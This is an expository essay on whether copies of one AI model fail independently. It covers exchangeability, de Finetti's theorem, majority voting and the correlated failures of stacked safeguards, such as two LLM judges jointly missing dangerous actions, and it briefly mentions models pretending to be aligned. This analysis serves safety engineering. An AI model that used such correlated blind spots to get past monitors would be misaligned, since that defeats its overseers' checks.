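# Do copies of one AI model fail independently? Exchangeable lifetimes, shared parameters and common causes

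## Copies, lifetimes, independence and exchangeability

An AI model in use is a large, fixed set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. An operator can load the same weights onto many machines, and each running instance is a *copy*. Copies therefore share the same training data and vulnerabilities, so anyone who relies on several of them needs to know how likely they are to fail together. Reliability engineers, who study how long things work before they break, can calculate the probability that all the units in a group fail by multiplying the failure probabilities of each unit. This *product rule* is valid when units fail independently, but whether copies of one model do so is disputed.

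Three copies of a model check the same spreadsheet, which contains a mistake. In tests, each copy missed 1% of mistakes, but that rate alone doesn't determine the chance that this mistake gets past all three. If the copies' misses are independent, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the copies always miss the same mistakes, the second and third checks add nothing and the chance is one in a hundred.

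Condorcet and then Laplace used probability theory to analyze the errors of courts. The probabilist Paul Lévy, in MacTutor's *The foundations of the calculus of probabilities*, objected that both had forgotten the errors we should fear most, those caused by circumstances that deceive all or nearly all of the judges at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports shared errors among nine language models that judged the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), while independence predicts fewer than one such item. Copies of a single model have more in common than these nine different models did.

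### Lifetimes without wear

A copy's *lifetime* is the time, or the number of tasks, until it first fails in a specified way, such as by approving a spreadsheet that contains a mistake.

The word "lifetime" comes from machinery and fits software a little awkwardly. A bearing wears out with use, but a model's weights are the same after a million tasks as before the first. Its lifetime ends when some input or condition triggers a fault that was already there. The trigger might be an ambiguous instruction, a document too long for the copy to handle, or a phrase that an attacker has found. When this happens is partly random, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive when, and because a language model usually picks each word by a random draw, so the same input may cause a failure on one run and not on the next.

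The *failure propensity*, p, is a copy's long-run chance of failing on a task or within a stated period. If p stays at 0.01 per task and the tasks are independent given p, the copy gets through 100 tasks with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and lasts 100 tasks on average. A copy that has survived 1,000 tasks is no more likely to fail on its next task than a new one. Ageing together can explain why two bearings from one batch fail in the same month, but it can't explain why two copies fail together, because copies do not age. The explanation must be something else, such as the same input reaching both, or coincidence.

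In *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis*, Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues strictly distinguish propensity from probability. They define a propensity as a tendency in the physical world that appears as a relative frequency, and a probability as one person's disposition to take either side of a bet. On this view, the propensity to fail, p, is a property of the copy and its working conditions; they work with the propensity to survive, 1 − p. The probability is held by whoever assesses the copy and changes when that person learns something. An assessor who is unsure of p can express that doubt as a probability distribution over its possible values.

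The engineer's 1% also has meaning only relative to a class of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man whose chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is classed as a male, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor. Similarly, suppose that 2% of spreadsheet mistakes are of one subtle kind, and that a copy misses half of those and catches everything else. The copy misses 1% of mistakes overall, but no individual mistake has a 1% chance of getting past it.

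### Any copy or every copy

Engineers call a system *series* if it fails when any of its units fails, and *parallel* if it fails only when all of them do. The names come from electrical circuits, but they also apply to copies that have no connection between them. The three checkers form a parallel system if one objection is enough to stop the work. A thousand copies that answer customers' questions, each with access to confidential files, form a series system if the operator counts a single leak as a failure of the service.

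The same copies can be in parallel and in series at once. If one objection stops the work, the three checkers are in parallel for missed mistakes, because a mistake gets through only if all three miss it. They are in series for false alarms, because any one of them can hold up a correct spreadsheet.

For n copies with the same known p, the product rule gives an *all-fail probability* of pⁿ and an *any-fail probability* of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one copy fails is 2.97% for three copies and 99.996% for a thousand. Dependence between the copies can raise the all-fail probability and lower the any-fail probability, so the product rule can underestimate the risk of failure in a parallel system and overestimate it in a series system with the same copies.

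### A coin of unknown bias

Two outcomes are *independent* if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Bernardo and Smith (2000) point out in *Modelling*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian statistics, that an independence model allows no learning from experience. An assessor who believes that copies fail independently with probability 1%, and then watches fifty of them fail in one morning, must still give the fifty-first a 1% chance of failing, which few people would do.

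A box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look alike. One kind lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Someone takes a coin from the box and tosses it repeatedly. For anyone who knows which kind it is, the tosses are independent, so a run of heads doesn't change the chance of heads on the next toss. This is *conditional independence*, which means independence given some other quantity, here the coin's bias.

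Each toss gives evidence about the coin's kind to an observer who does not know it. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.5. After one head, the coin is of the 80% kind with probability 0.8, and the chance of a second head rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two heads in a row therefore have probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, whereas the product rule gives 0.25. The tosses are dependent because the first head changes what the observer can infer about the coin, even though it has no effect on the second toss itself.

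However, the probability of a sequence of tosses depends only on the number of heads. Heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have probability 0.08. Outcomes are *exchangeable* when their joint probability stays the same however they are relabelled. If copies fail exchangeably, an assessor who learns that exactly one of three has failed has no reason to suspect copy A more than copy B or copy C.

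Exchangeable copies can behave differently. One may catch what another misses, just as one coin yields both heads and tails, but the assessor cannot say in advance which copy it will be. Exchangeable copies can also be independent. Kirsch (2018) notes in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* that independent outcomes with the same probability are exchangeable, and that there are many other examples of exchangeability. A box with only one kind of coin gives the independent case.

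Exchangeability is a judgement, and people can decline to make it. Bernardo and Smith use the example of a drawing pin that lands point up or point down. Most observers would treat tosses of one pin under constant conditions as exchangeable. If the odd tosses used a metal pin and the even tosses a plastic-coated one, they might treat tosses as exchangeable only within each series. More generally, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, thinks that the account of chance built on exchangeability assumes symmetries in rational belief that should not be there. He does not dispute the mathematics, but questions whether anyone is obliged to start from the symmetry.

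### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that the coin from the box is much more than an example. Take an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, and suppose that every finite stretch of it is exchangeable. Then there is a distribution μ such that, for any number n of outcomes,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

On the left, Xᵢ is the outcome for copy i (1 for a failure, 0 for none) and xᵢ is a particular value of that outcome, so the left side is the probability of one exact pattern of failures. On the right, k is the number of failures in that pattern and p is the failure propensity. If p is known, the product rule gives the pattern a probability of pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages this probability over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted by the *mixing distribution* μ.

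For the box of coins, μ puts half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8, so the integral becomes a sum. The probability of two heads is ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.34, as before. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes any such sequence as equivalent to repeated flips of a coin whose probability of heads is drawn from some distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023) proves the theorem using an urn. Suppose N outcomes include s failures. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those failures is equally probable, so the first n outcomes behave like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, s of them red. If N is enormous, removing a few balls hardly changes the mix, and the draws are almost independent, with p = s/N. Since s is unknown, the proof averages over its possible values, and as N grows without limit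 this average becomes the theorem's integral. The argument shows that p is the long-run proportion of failures. It also shows why the theorem requires an infinite sequence, a condition no real fleet meets exactly.

The theorem also gives a rule for learning. After k failures in n outcomes, the assessor multiplies the weight on each value of p by pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and rescales the weights to sum to one. Three heads in a row favour the 80% coin by 64 to 1, and the chance of a fourth head is then about 0.79.

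### How much the outcomes depend on each other

The strength of the dependence follows in a few lines. The covariance of two outcomes is E[XᵢXⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ], where E stands for the expected value. The product XᵢXⱼ equals 1 only when both copies fail. Given p, that happens with probability p², so E[XᵢXⱼ] = E[p²]. Each copy taken alone fails with probability E[p]. Hence

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p)

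The covariance of two outcomes is the variance of the propensity behind them. A variance cannot be negative, so values from an exchangeable sequence are never negatively correlated, as O'Neill (2009) finds in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*. The covariance is zero only if μ puts all its weight on a single value, so that p is known. Similarly, according to an exercise from the University of Helsinki, past data would have no role in predicting the next outcome only if p were perfectly known.

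For two copies with average propensity m, the chance that both fail is m² + Var(p), and the chance that neither fails is (1 − m)² + Var(p). Compared with the product rule, uncertainty about a shared p therefore raises the failure probability of a two-copy parallel system by Var(p) and lowers that of a two-copy series system by the same amount. In the coin example, Var(p) is 0.09, the difference between 0.34 and 0.25.

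In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply this to repeated attempts by one language model at one problem. They treat the attempts as exchangeable and write the correlation between two of them as ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)), which is 0 when the attempts are independent and 1 when they all succeed or all fail together. They then calculate the effective number of attempts as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts give about as precise an estimate of the model's success rate as ten independent ones.

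That figure measures the precision of an estimate and does not directly give the chance that all n copies fail. That chance is E[pⁿ], and as n grows it falls towards the probability that μ assigns to p = 1, the cases in which the model always fails. More copies do not help with any mistakes that the model never catches. *Odds Law* (2026) reaches a similar result for majority votes, where the chance of a wrong verdict levels off at the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

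Errors in the same data can be both conditionally independent and strongly correlated overall. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of two draws from the same model correlated at 0.906. By the formula above, thirty draws with that correlation are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. When errors were measured relative to the mean error for the same item and run, the correlation between two members of a team fell to between −0.010 and +0.032, which is what independent sampling implies.

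So "p is known" has to mean that p is known for each mistake, not only on average. An operator may know to three decimal places that a copy misses 1% of mistakes and still not know p for the mistake now on the screen. Var(p) across mistakes is then above zero, and when three copies check the same mistake, their misses are correlated.

### Four positions

People who accept this mathematics can still disagree about whether copies fail independently. Defenders of the product rule hold that it is at least approximately right once testing has fixed p closely and the copies work on separate inputs, because one copy's failure then gives no information about the next. The two-stage argument of Singpurwalla and colleagues is that independent lifetimes require independent propensities as well as independent outcomes given those propensities, which makes exchangeability the more natural judgement for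 copies with one set of weights. The common-cause objection is that even a perfectly known failure rate does not account for a single input, fault or update that makes several copies fail at once. Others object that copies with different instructions, tools and users differ from one another, like the metal pin and the plastic-coated one, and so are not interchangeable.

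## The case for multiplying failure probabilities

The best argument for the product rule is that copies of a model run separately. An operator with a thousand copies seldom gives them all the same task. One copy answers a question about a tax form while another repairs a program, and neither has any information about the other. The weights stay fixed, so a failure in one copy does not change the others. Each copy also makes its own random draws as it picks words.

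The copies do share weak spots, but that alone need not make them fail together. Take the earlier model that misses half of the subtle mistakes and nothing else. Suppose two copies check two different spreadsheets, each with one mistake picked at random. If the first copy meets a subtle mistake, the second is no more likely to meet one. Both copies miss with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, as the product rule gives. More generally, write p(x) for the failure propensity on input x and m for its average. If X and Y are separate random inputs, the chance that both copies fail is

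E[p(X) p(Y)] = E[p(X)] E[p(Y)] = m²

and this holds however much p(x) varies from one input to another.

The assessor still needs to know m, which they can estimate from tests. If they start with equal weight on every value of p and then see 100 failures in 10,000 test tasks, their mixing distribution will have a mean near 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The probability that two copies both fail, m² + Var(p), is then about 1% larger than m², the value the product rule gives. After ten tests without a failure, it would be 85% larger. On this argument, exchangeability matters mainly while data are scarce, and with enough testing the exchangeable model gives nearly the same result as the product rule.

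### Multiplying across a deployment

Published examples of anyone multiplying across deployed copies are rare. The nearest ones multiply across queries, the requests that users send, whichever copies answer them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to estimate from a small test how likely a model is to misbehave at least once in a large deployment. They give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. For n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the "aggregate risk" is

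1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the any-fail formula with a separate propensity for each query. It is a careful use of the product rule because, once the query is fixed, the only remaining randomness is in the choice of words. Small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

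A small test will probably miss the few most dangerous queries, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in their test set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the method doesn't cover an attack that thousands of users suddenly copy from one another.

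*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) multiplies probabilities in a similar way to find the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. Its 7,725 queries consist of 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each. Paraphrases of the same question probably carry similar risks, so the set may be equivalent to far fewer than 7,725 independent queries.

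### Majority votes

AI developers rely on the product rule most openly when they ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Each answer comes from a separate *run*. Running one copy five times is equivalent to running five copies once each, provided every run starts afresh.

Suppose each run is wrong with probability 0.1. A majority vote of three runs is wrong if at least two of them are. The chance that two particular runs are wrong and the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and there are three ways to choose the two, so exactly two are wrong with probability 0.027. All three are wrong with probability 0.001. The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

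With five runs, at least three must be wrong:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.86%. The calculation assumes that every run has the same known error rate and that the errors are independent. It also counts all wrong answers as votes for the same wrong answer, which is pessimistic if the runs give different wrong answers.

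Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, build a system for business tasks on this formula. They assume that runs with different random seeds err independently. For runs with a 5% error rate, the formula gives an error rate of 0.116% for a vote among five runs. They report that votes among up to thirteen runs reach 3.4 errors per million, which is the target of the Six Sigma method of quality control, but the formula gives about 1.0 per million for thirteen such runs. According to their appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so it is unclear to what extent the figures listed as experimental results come from counting real errors.

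Their own correlation figures are also hard to reconcile with these results. They put the correlation between errors at 0.42 for runs of one model, 0.18 for runs of one model at varied temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of words is), and 0.08 for models from different families. In their formula for correlated errors, all the runs act as a single run with probability ρ, the correlation, and independently otherwise. By that formula, a vote of five is wrong about 0.5% of the time for models from different families, 1.0% for copies of one model at varied temperatures, and 2.2% for copies without that variation.

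Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a system could tolerate a correlation ρ of about 0.99. This looks like an algebra mistake, because their expression for the largest tolerable ρ actually gives 1 − ρ. Under their formula, solved correctly, thirteen runs meet the target only if ρ is below about 0.00005.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger result in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to fresh runs of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each run received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For every move, they collected votes until one answer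 led all others by k votes.

In their error model, the right answer competes against a single wrong one. If a run errs with probability p, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

and raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single run per move would almost certainly fail somewhere. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which is why voting looks so cheap under independence. They chose a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

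Their formulas assume independence, but they also tested that assumption. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because, at an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error in the first run had a one in four chance of recurring in the second, the runs would share no errors about 6% of the time.

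Meyerson and colleagues also tried to make errors less correlated. Early experiments suggested that a very long or badly formatted answer was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so they discarded such answers and sampled again, where many developers would repair the format and keep the answer. If every move had the same error rate and errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run would both be wrong on one or two moves at most. The number was much higher when they counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding those answers reduced it.

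Some correlation between errors remained, and one move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which lay under ten smaller disks. The paper acknowledges that a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and that one such move can be enough to ruin a long task.

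A vote can succeed even if the runs aren't fully independent, as long as the right answer is more likely than any wrong one on every move and there are enough votes. The perfect solution therefore doesn't show that the runs were independent. The Towers of Hanoi probably suits this method unusually well, since its moves are similar and the prompt contains the strategy.

### Checkers and layers of defence

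A model can also check its own output. In *Odds Law*, a checker that approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an approved answer is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. An answer that starts with a 55% chance of being right has an 83% chance after one approval and a 99.92% chance after five. The multiplication is valid only if the checkers' errors are independent given whether the answer is right. If five runs of one model always return the same verdict, the chance after five approvals is still 83%.

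Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for what goes wrong when one family of models both writes software and checks it. Let b(x) be the chance that the writer introduces a flaw on task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. Flaws then escape at the rate

E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the product rule, and the second is positive if the model tends to overlook flaws on the same tasks where it tends to write them. An engineer can look for this by comparing how often the checker misses the model's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the writer makes a flaw on 5% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of planted flaws. The product rule gives an escape rate of 1%, but if the checker misses 60% of the model's own flaws, the real rate is 3%.

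Arguments for layered safeguards use the same multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the product of the layers' miss rates as a starting point that needs correcting where independence fails. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies across seven layers. It argues that the layers are independent because they come from five fields, including cryptography and aviation safety, and use different features of the input. It also estimates that about 8% of attacks would get through at a correlation of 0.7, though this figure comes from a heuristic interpolation between full independence and full correlation.

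In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether alignment techniques, the methods meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven "failure modes", conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

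Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor all fit easily into current practice, and their failure modes overlap almost completely. All three can fail when capability jumps suddenly, when a model only pretends to be aligned, or when judging an answer is as hard as producing one. They also share two failure modes involving harmful behaviour that spreads beyond what the training covered. By contrast, debate between AI systems before a human judge and direct changes to a model's internal representations share only one of the seven failure modes, the risk that a model generalizes dangerously from its alignment training. That risk affects six of the seven techniques.

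Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument and call them exploratory. They attach no probabilities to the failure modes, so readers can use their table to question a product of failure probabilities but not to calculate a better estimate.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the error from multiplying failure probabilities, using 560 actions that safeguards ought to block, such as deleting a production database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Multiplying those rates gives 1.1% for actions missed by both judges, but the measured figure was 5.2%. When Yang paired one judge with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4%, multiplication gave 1.4% and the measured figure was 1.3%. Multiplication was therefore accurate for two safeguards that work in different ways, but gave much too low a figure for two language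 models. The accurate result has limits, because no attacker was adapting to the safeguards, and the rules and judges were less independent on actions from a domain that the rules did not target.

### When every copy gets the same input

If both copies check the same spreadsheet instead of separate ones, their average miss rate is still 1%, but they are much more likely to both miss the mistake. The mistake is subtle with probability 0.02, and then each copy misses it with probability 0.5, so both miss it with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, fifty times the product rule's figure. For three copies, the probability is 0.0025, or 2,500 times the product rule's one in a million.

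The main difficulty for the product rule is that redundancy requires copies to run on the same input, because a second checker is no help if it looks at another spreadsheet. Runs on different inputs may be nearly independent, but that argument does not apply to redundancy, which is where very small failure probabilities are expected.

How much this matters depends on how the errors are spread over the inputs. In each row below, a single run is wrong 10% of the time on average, and runs on the same question are independent given that question's error rate.

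| Error rates on individual questions | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 2.8% | 0.86% | practically 0 |
| 40% on a quarter of questions, 0 on the rest | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| 100% on a tenth of questions, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, no question makes a run more likely to be wrong than right, so the error floor in *Odds Law* is zero and a larger vote still helps. But a developer who measures only the 10% average can't tell which row applies.

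Two papers derive error bounds that assume independence, then report data that don't fit the assumption. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which uses language models to predict how people would vote, gives a bound on the error of repeated independent runs. But in its tests, five runs of Claude all returned the same vote for more than 99% of voters, and five runs did no better than one for the worst-served group. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves a similar bound for AI workers on coding tasks, but a majority of its workers failed in 23 of 55 cases, which it presents as evidence against independence. In the model of *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

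Defenders can reply that the runs need not receive identical inputs. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect every run. This should help when the wording causes the error, but it will do little for a mistake that the model fails to detect under any wording.

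## The two-stage argument for shared failure propensities

Copies of a model given differently worded prompts still process them with the same weights. Singpurwalla and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much such a common origin matters. They consider machines, networks and living organisms, whose components often share materials, a manufacturer and working conditions, so evidence that one component is sturdy is also evidence about the rest. They conclude that anyone who assumes lifetimes are independent must justify this "at a minimum, via a two-stage argument", which argues for independence first between the propensities and then between the outcomes given those propensities.

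Their example is a series system of two components, which survives only if both components survive. Nobody repairs or replaces a failed component, and the working conditions are constant and known. Let q = 1 − p be a component's propensity to survive until some future time. Singpurwalla and colleagues define the system's *survivability* as the assessor's probability that both components will still be working then. Because this probability is personal, it can change even if the components do not.

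### Three ways to generate two lifetimes

To simulate two components with a *shared* propensity, a computer draws one value of q from the assessor's distribution and uses it for both, like picking one coin from a box and tossing it twice. Singpurwalla and colleagues think a shared propensity suits components the assessor judges to be similar, such as two picked at random from a batch of identically manufactured units.

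The computer simulates *independent* propensities by drawing q₁ for one component and, separately, q₂ for the other. This is like tossing one coin from each of two boxes that were filled separately. Each component's outcome depends only on its own propensity, and knowing q₁ would not change anyone's opinion of q₂.

Between these cases are *linked* propensities, where q₁ and q₂ differ but tend to be high or low together. Singpurwalla and colleagues take one such distribution from the statisticians Ingram Olkin and Ruixue Liu. It starts from three independent positive random quantities, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and sets

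q₁ = U₁ / (U₁ + U₃) and q₂ = U₂ / (U₂ + U₃)

U₁ affects only one component and U₂ only the other, but a large U₃ lowers both propensities.

Now suppose the assessor knows nothing about the components and considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each component alone then survives with probability 1/2, whichever simulation is used. If the propensity is shared, both survive with probability

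E[q²] = ∫₀¹ q² dq = 1/3

If the propensities are independent, the probability is E[q₁] E[q₂] = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the familiar answer. The difference, 1/12, is the variance of q, which is also the variance of p.

For linked propensities, the probability is

E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁] E[q₂] + ρ √(Var(q₁) Var(q₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two propensities. In Olkin and Liu's distribution with uniform propensities, ρ is 0.478, so both components survive with probability 0.25 + 0.478 × 0.083 = 0.290.

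| Propensities | Both survive | At least one survives | One survives, given that the other did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Linked, correlation 0.478 | 0.290 | 0.710 | 0.580 |
| Independent | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Singpurwalla and colleagues give only the first column and say that extending it to parallel systems is straightforward. As they point out, assuming independence is cautious for a series system, although it is reckless for a parallel one.

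The correlation between propensities does not by itself determine how far the answer moves from 1/4. With another distribution, under which both propensities probably lie close to 0.5, Singpurwalla and colleagues find a survivability of only 0.255 at nearly the same correlation, 0.484. They suggest that this second family of distributions tends to give more cautious answers, but warn that its variance was also much smaller. The variance is the likelier explanation, because the formula for linked propensities contains only the means, the variances and ρ. Two copies can therefore have almost perfectly correlated propensities and still fail almost independently, if the assessor already knows both propensities well.

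Singpurwalla and colleagues stop at two components and call larger systems a challenge, because joint distributions for many linked propensities are hard to construct. A single shared propensity is much easier to extend. If it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, n components all survive with probability ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1). For ten components, the probability that all survive is 1/11, or about 9%, and the probability that all fail is the same. With independent propensities, each of these probabilities is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

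### Independent given the propensity

In the shared case, the computer draws the two lifetimes independently given the same q, so they are independent for someone who knows q. For everyone else, they are exchangeable but not independent, like two tosses of the coin from the box, and their probabilities may not be multiplied.

Singpurwalla and Youngren (1989) had made this point about machine components in *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments*. They judge two lifetimes independent given the components' failure rates and the harshness of the environment, but dependent when the harshness is unknown.

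*Modeling failures times with dependent renewal type models via exchangeability* (Coen, Gutiérrez and Mena, 2019) applies the idea to the times between failures of mining machines. If a repair does not make a machine as good as new, these times may not be independent, so the paper treats them as exchangeable. As with the coin, the times are independent only when the shared quantity is known.

An assessor can ordinarily arrive at independence in two ways, both of which also require conditional independence. Either each unit has its own propensity and the assessor judges these propensities independent, or the assessor knows the propensities. Known propensities are trivially independent, because evidence about one unit cannot change the assessor's opinion about a propensity that is already known.

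### Copies with one set of weights

Judging the copies' propensities independent would have strange consequences. Suppose an operator starts with a uniform distribution for p, runs one copy on 1,000 test tasks and sees no failures. The operator then gives one new task to each of 1,000 other copies. If their propensities are independent of the tested copy's, the test provides no evidence about them. Each still fails with probability 1/2, and at least one failure is practically certain.

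Developers test a few running instances of a model and apply the results to all the others, which makes sense only if the copies' propensities to fail are shared or closely linked. So an operator who takes a failure rate from tests of one copy and multiplies it across a fleet cannot defend the multiplication by saying that the propensities are independent.

With a shared p, the 1,000 clean tests leave the operator with a mixing distribution whose density is 1001(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance that all 1,000 new copies succeed is then

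∫₀¹ 1001 (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ dp = 1001/2001

or about 50%. If the operator instead treats p as known and equal to its mean, 1/1,002, the product rule gives 37%. The first failure would also be informative. If the next copy to run fails, the probability of failure for each remaining copy doubles, from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

Defenders of the product rule can still take the other route and say that p is known, or nearly so. In the earlier example of 100 failures in 10,000 tests, one more failure raises the predicted rate only from 1.01% to 1.02%. The product rule's error is about 1% for two copies, 3% for three and 53% for ten, but the chance that all ten fail is so small that few operators would care.

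That reply still covers only copies that work on separate tasks.

A critic might also object that the dependence reflects only the assessor's uncertainty, because the copies have some definite p and fail independently given that p. Singpurwalla and colleagues could accept this, since they treat probability as personal. An engineer who knows p and a customer who does not can disagree about independence without either being wrong.

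However, the dependence can also appear in frequencies. Suppose a company releases many models, and p is 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the rest, like the coins in the box. Across all the releases, two copies of the same model would both fail in 34% of cases, compared with 25% for copies of two separately chosen models. A customer who cannot tell which kind of model is on offer faces a 34% chance that both copies will fail, and this figure depends on nothing else about the customer's state of mind.

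Nuclear engineers use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for dependence that comes from uncertainty about a shared rate. If a plant has two valves of one type and engineers estimate the failure rate of both from the same records, an error in that estimate affects both valves. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, has published guidance on how to treat this correlation when calculating a plant's risk. Accounting for the correlation matters most where analysts would otherwise square an uncertain rate, as with two AI copies that must both fail.

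### What the argument assumes

The shared case starts from a judgement that the components are similar, which the mathematics doesn't justify. That judgement is unusually well supported for copies of a model, because they have exactly the same weights, whereas even two bearings from one batch differ in microscopic ways. Given the same input, instructions and settings, two copies have the same propensity to fail.

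But a propensity is also a property of the conditions under which something works, as Singpurwalla and colleagues stress. Copies that do different jobs may fail at different rates, and their propensities would then be linked rather than shared. We would have to measure how strongly they are linked. The 0.478 in the example comes from a distribution chosen for convenience, and we have no reason to expect that figure for copies of a model.

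In all three simulations, outcomes are also independent given the propensities. Singpurwalla and colleagues call dropping this condition an interesting generalization but do not pursue it. Their calculations therefore show what goes wrong when propensities are dependent, but not how often copies would fail together if their failure rate were known.

Finally, the words "at a minimum" are too strong as a statement of mathematics. Let X₁ and X₂ be the outcomes for two copies, with 1 for a failure and 0 for none. Their covariance has two parts:

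Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[Cov(X₁, X₂ | p₁, p₂)] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

Coen and colleagues use the same split for the number of failures up to two different times. The first term is the average covariance that remains when the propensities are known, and the second is the covariance between the propensities. The total covariance is zero if both terms are zero, or if one is positive and the other is equally negative. For two yes-or-no outcomes, zero covariance means that they are independent.

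For example, suppose that a shared p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If the copies fail independently given p, both fail with probability 0.26, which is 0.5² plus the variance of p, 0.01. Now suppose that the failures come from an attacker who finds it a little harder to reach both copies in the same hour. The chance that both fail is then 0.15 instead of 0.16 if p is 0.4, and 0.35 instead of 0.36 if p is 0.6. Averaged over the two values of p, both fail with probability 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, the product of their individual failure probabilities. The outcomes are therefore independent, even though the copies share the same uncertain propensity and their outcomes are dependent given p.

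This independence would disappear if the assessor learned that p was 0.4, because the second term would vanish and leave the outcomes negatively dependent. An operator could hardly count on such a balance in advance, so the two-stage argument still describes what a reasonable person would need to *justify* independence, even though it doesn't cover every case in which independence holds.

The two conditions are also slightly stronger than this small example needs. For one outcome from each of two copies, uncorrelated propensities are enough, since only their covariance appears in the formula. Over many tasks, dependence between uncorrelated propensities could still show up, for instance if an unusually high or low p₁ tends to come with an unusually high p₂.

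### A common environment

Singpurwalla and colleagues assume that the working conditions are known. Three decades earlier, Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986) studied unknown conditions in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*. They wrote that a harsh environment encourages early failure in all components, although engineers usually assumed that components fail independently.

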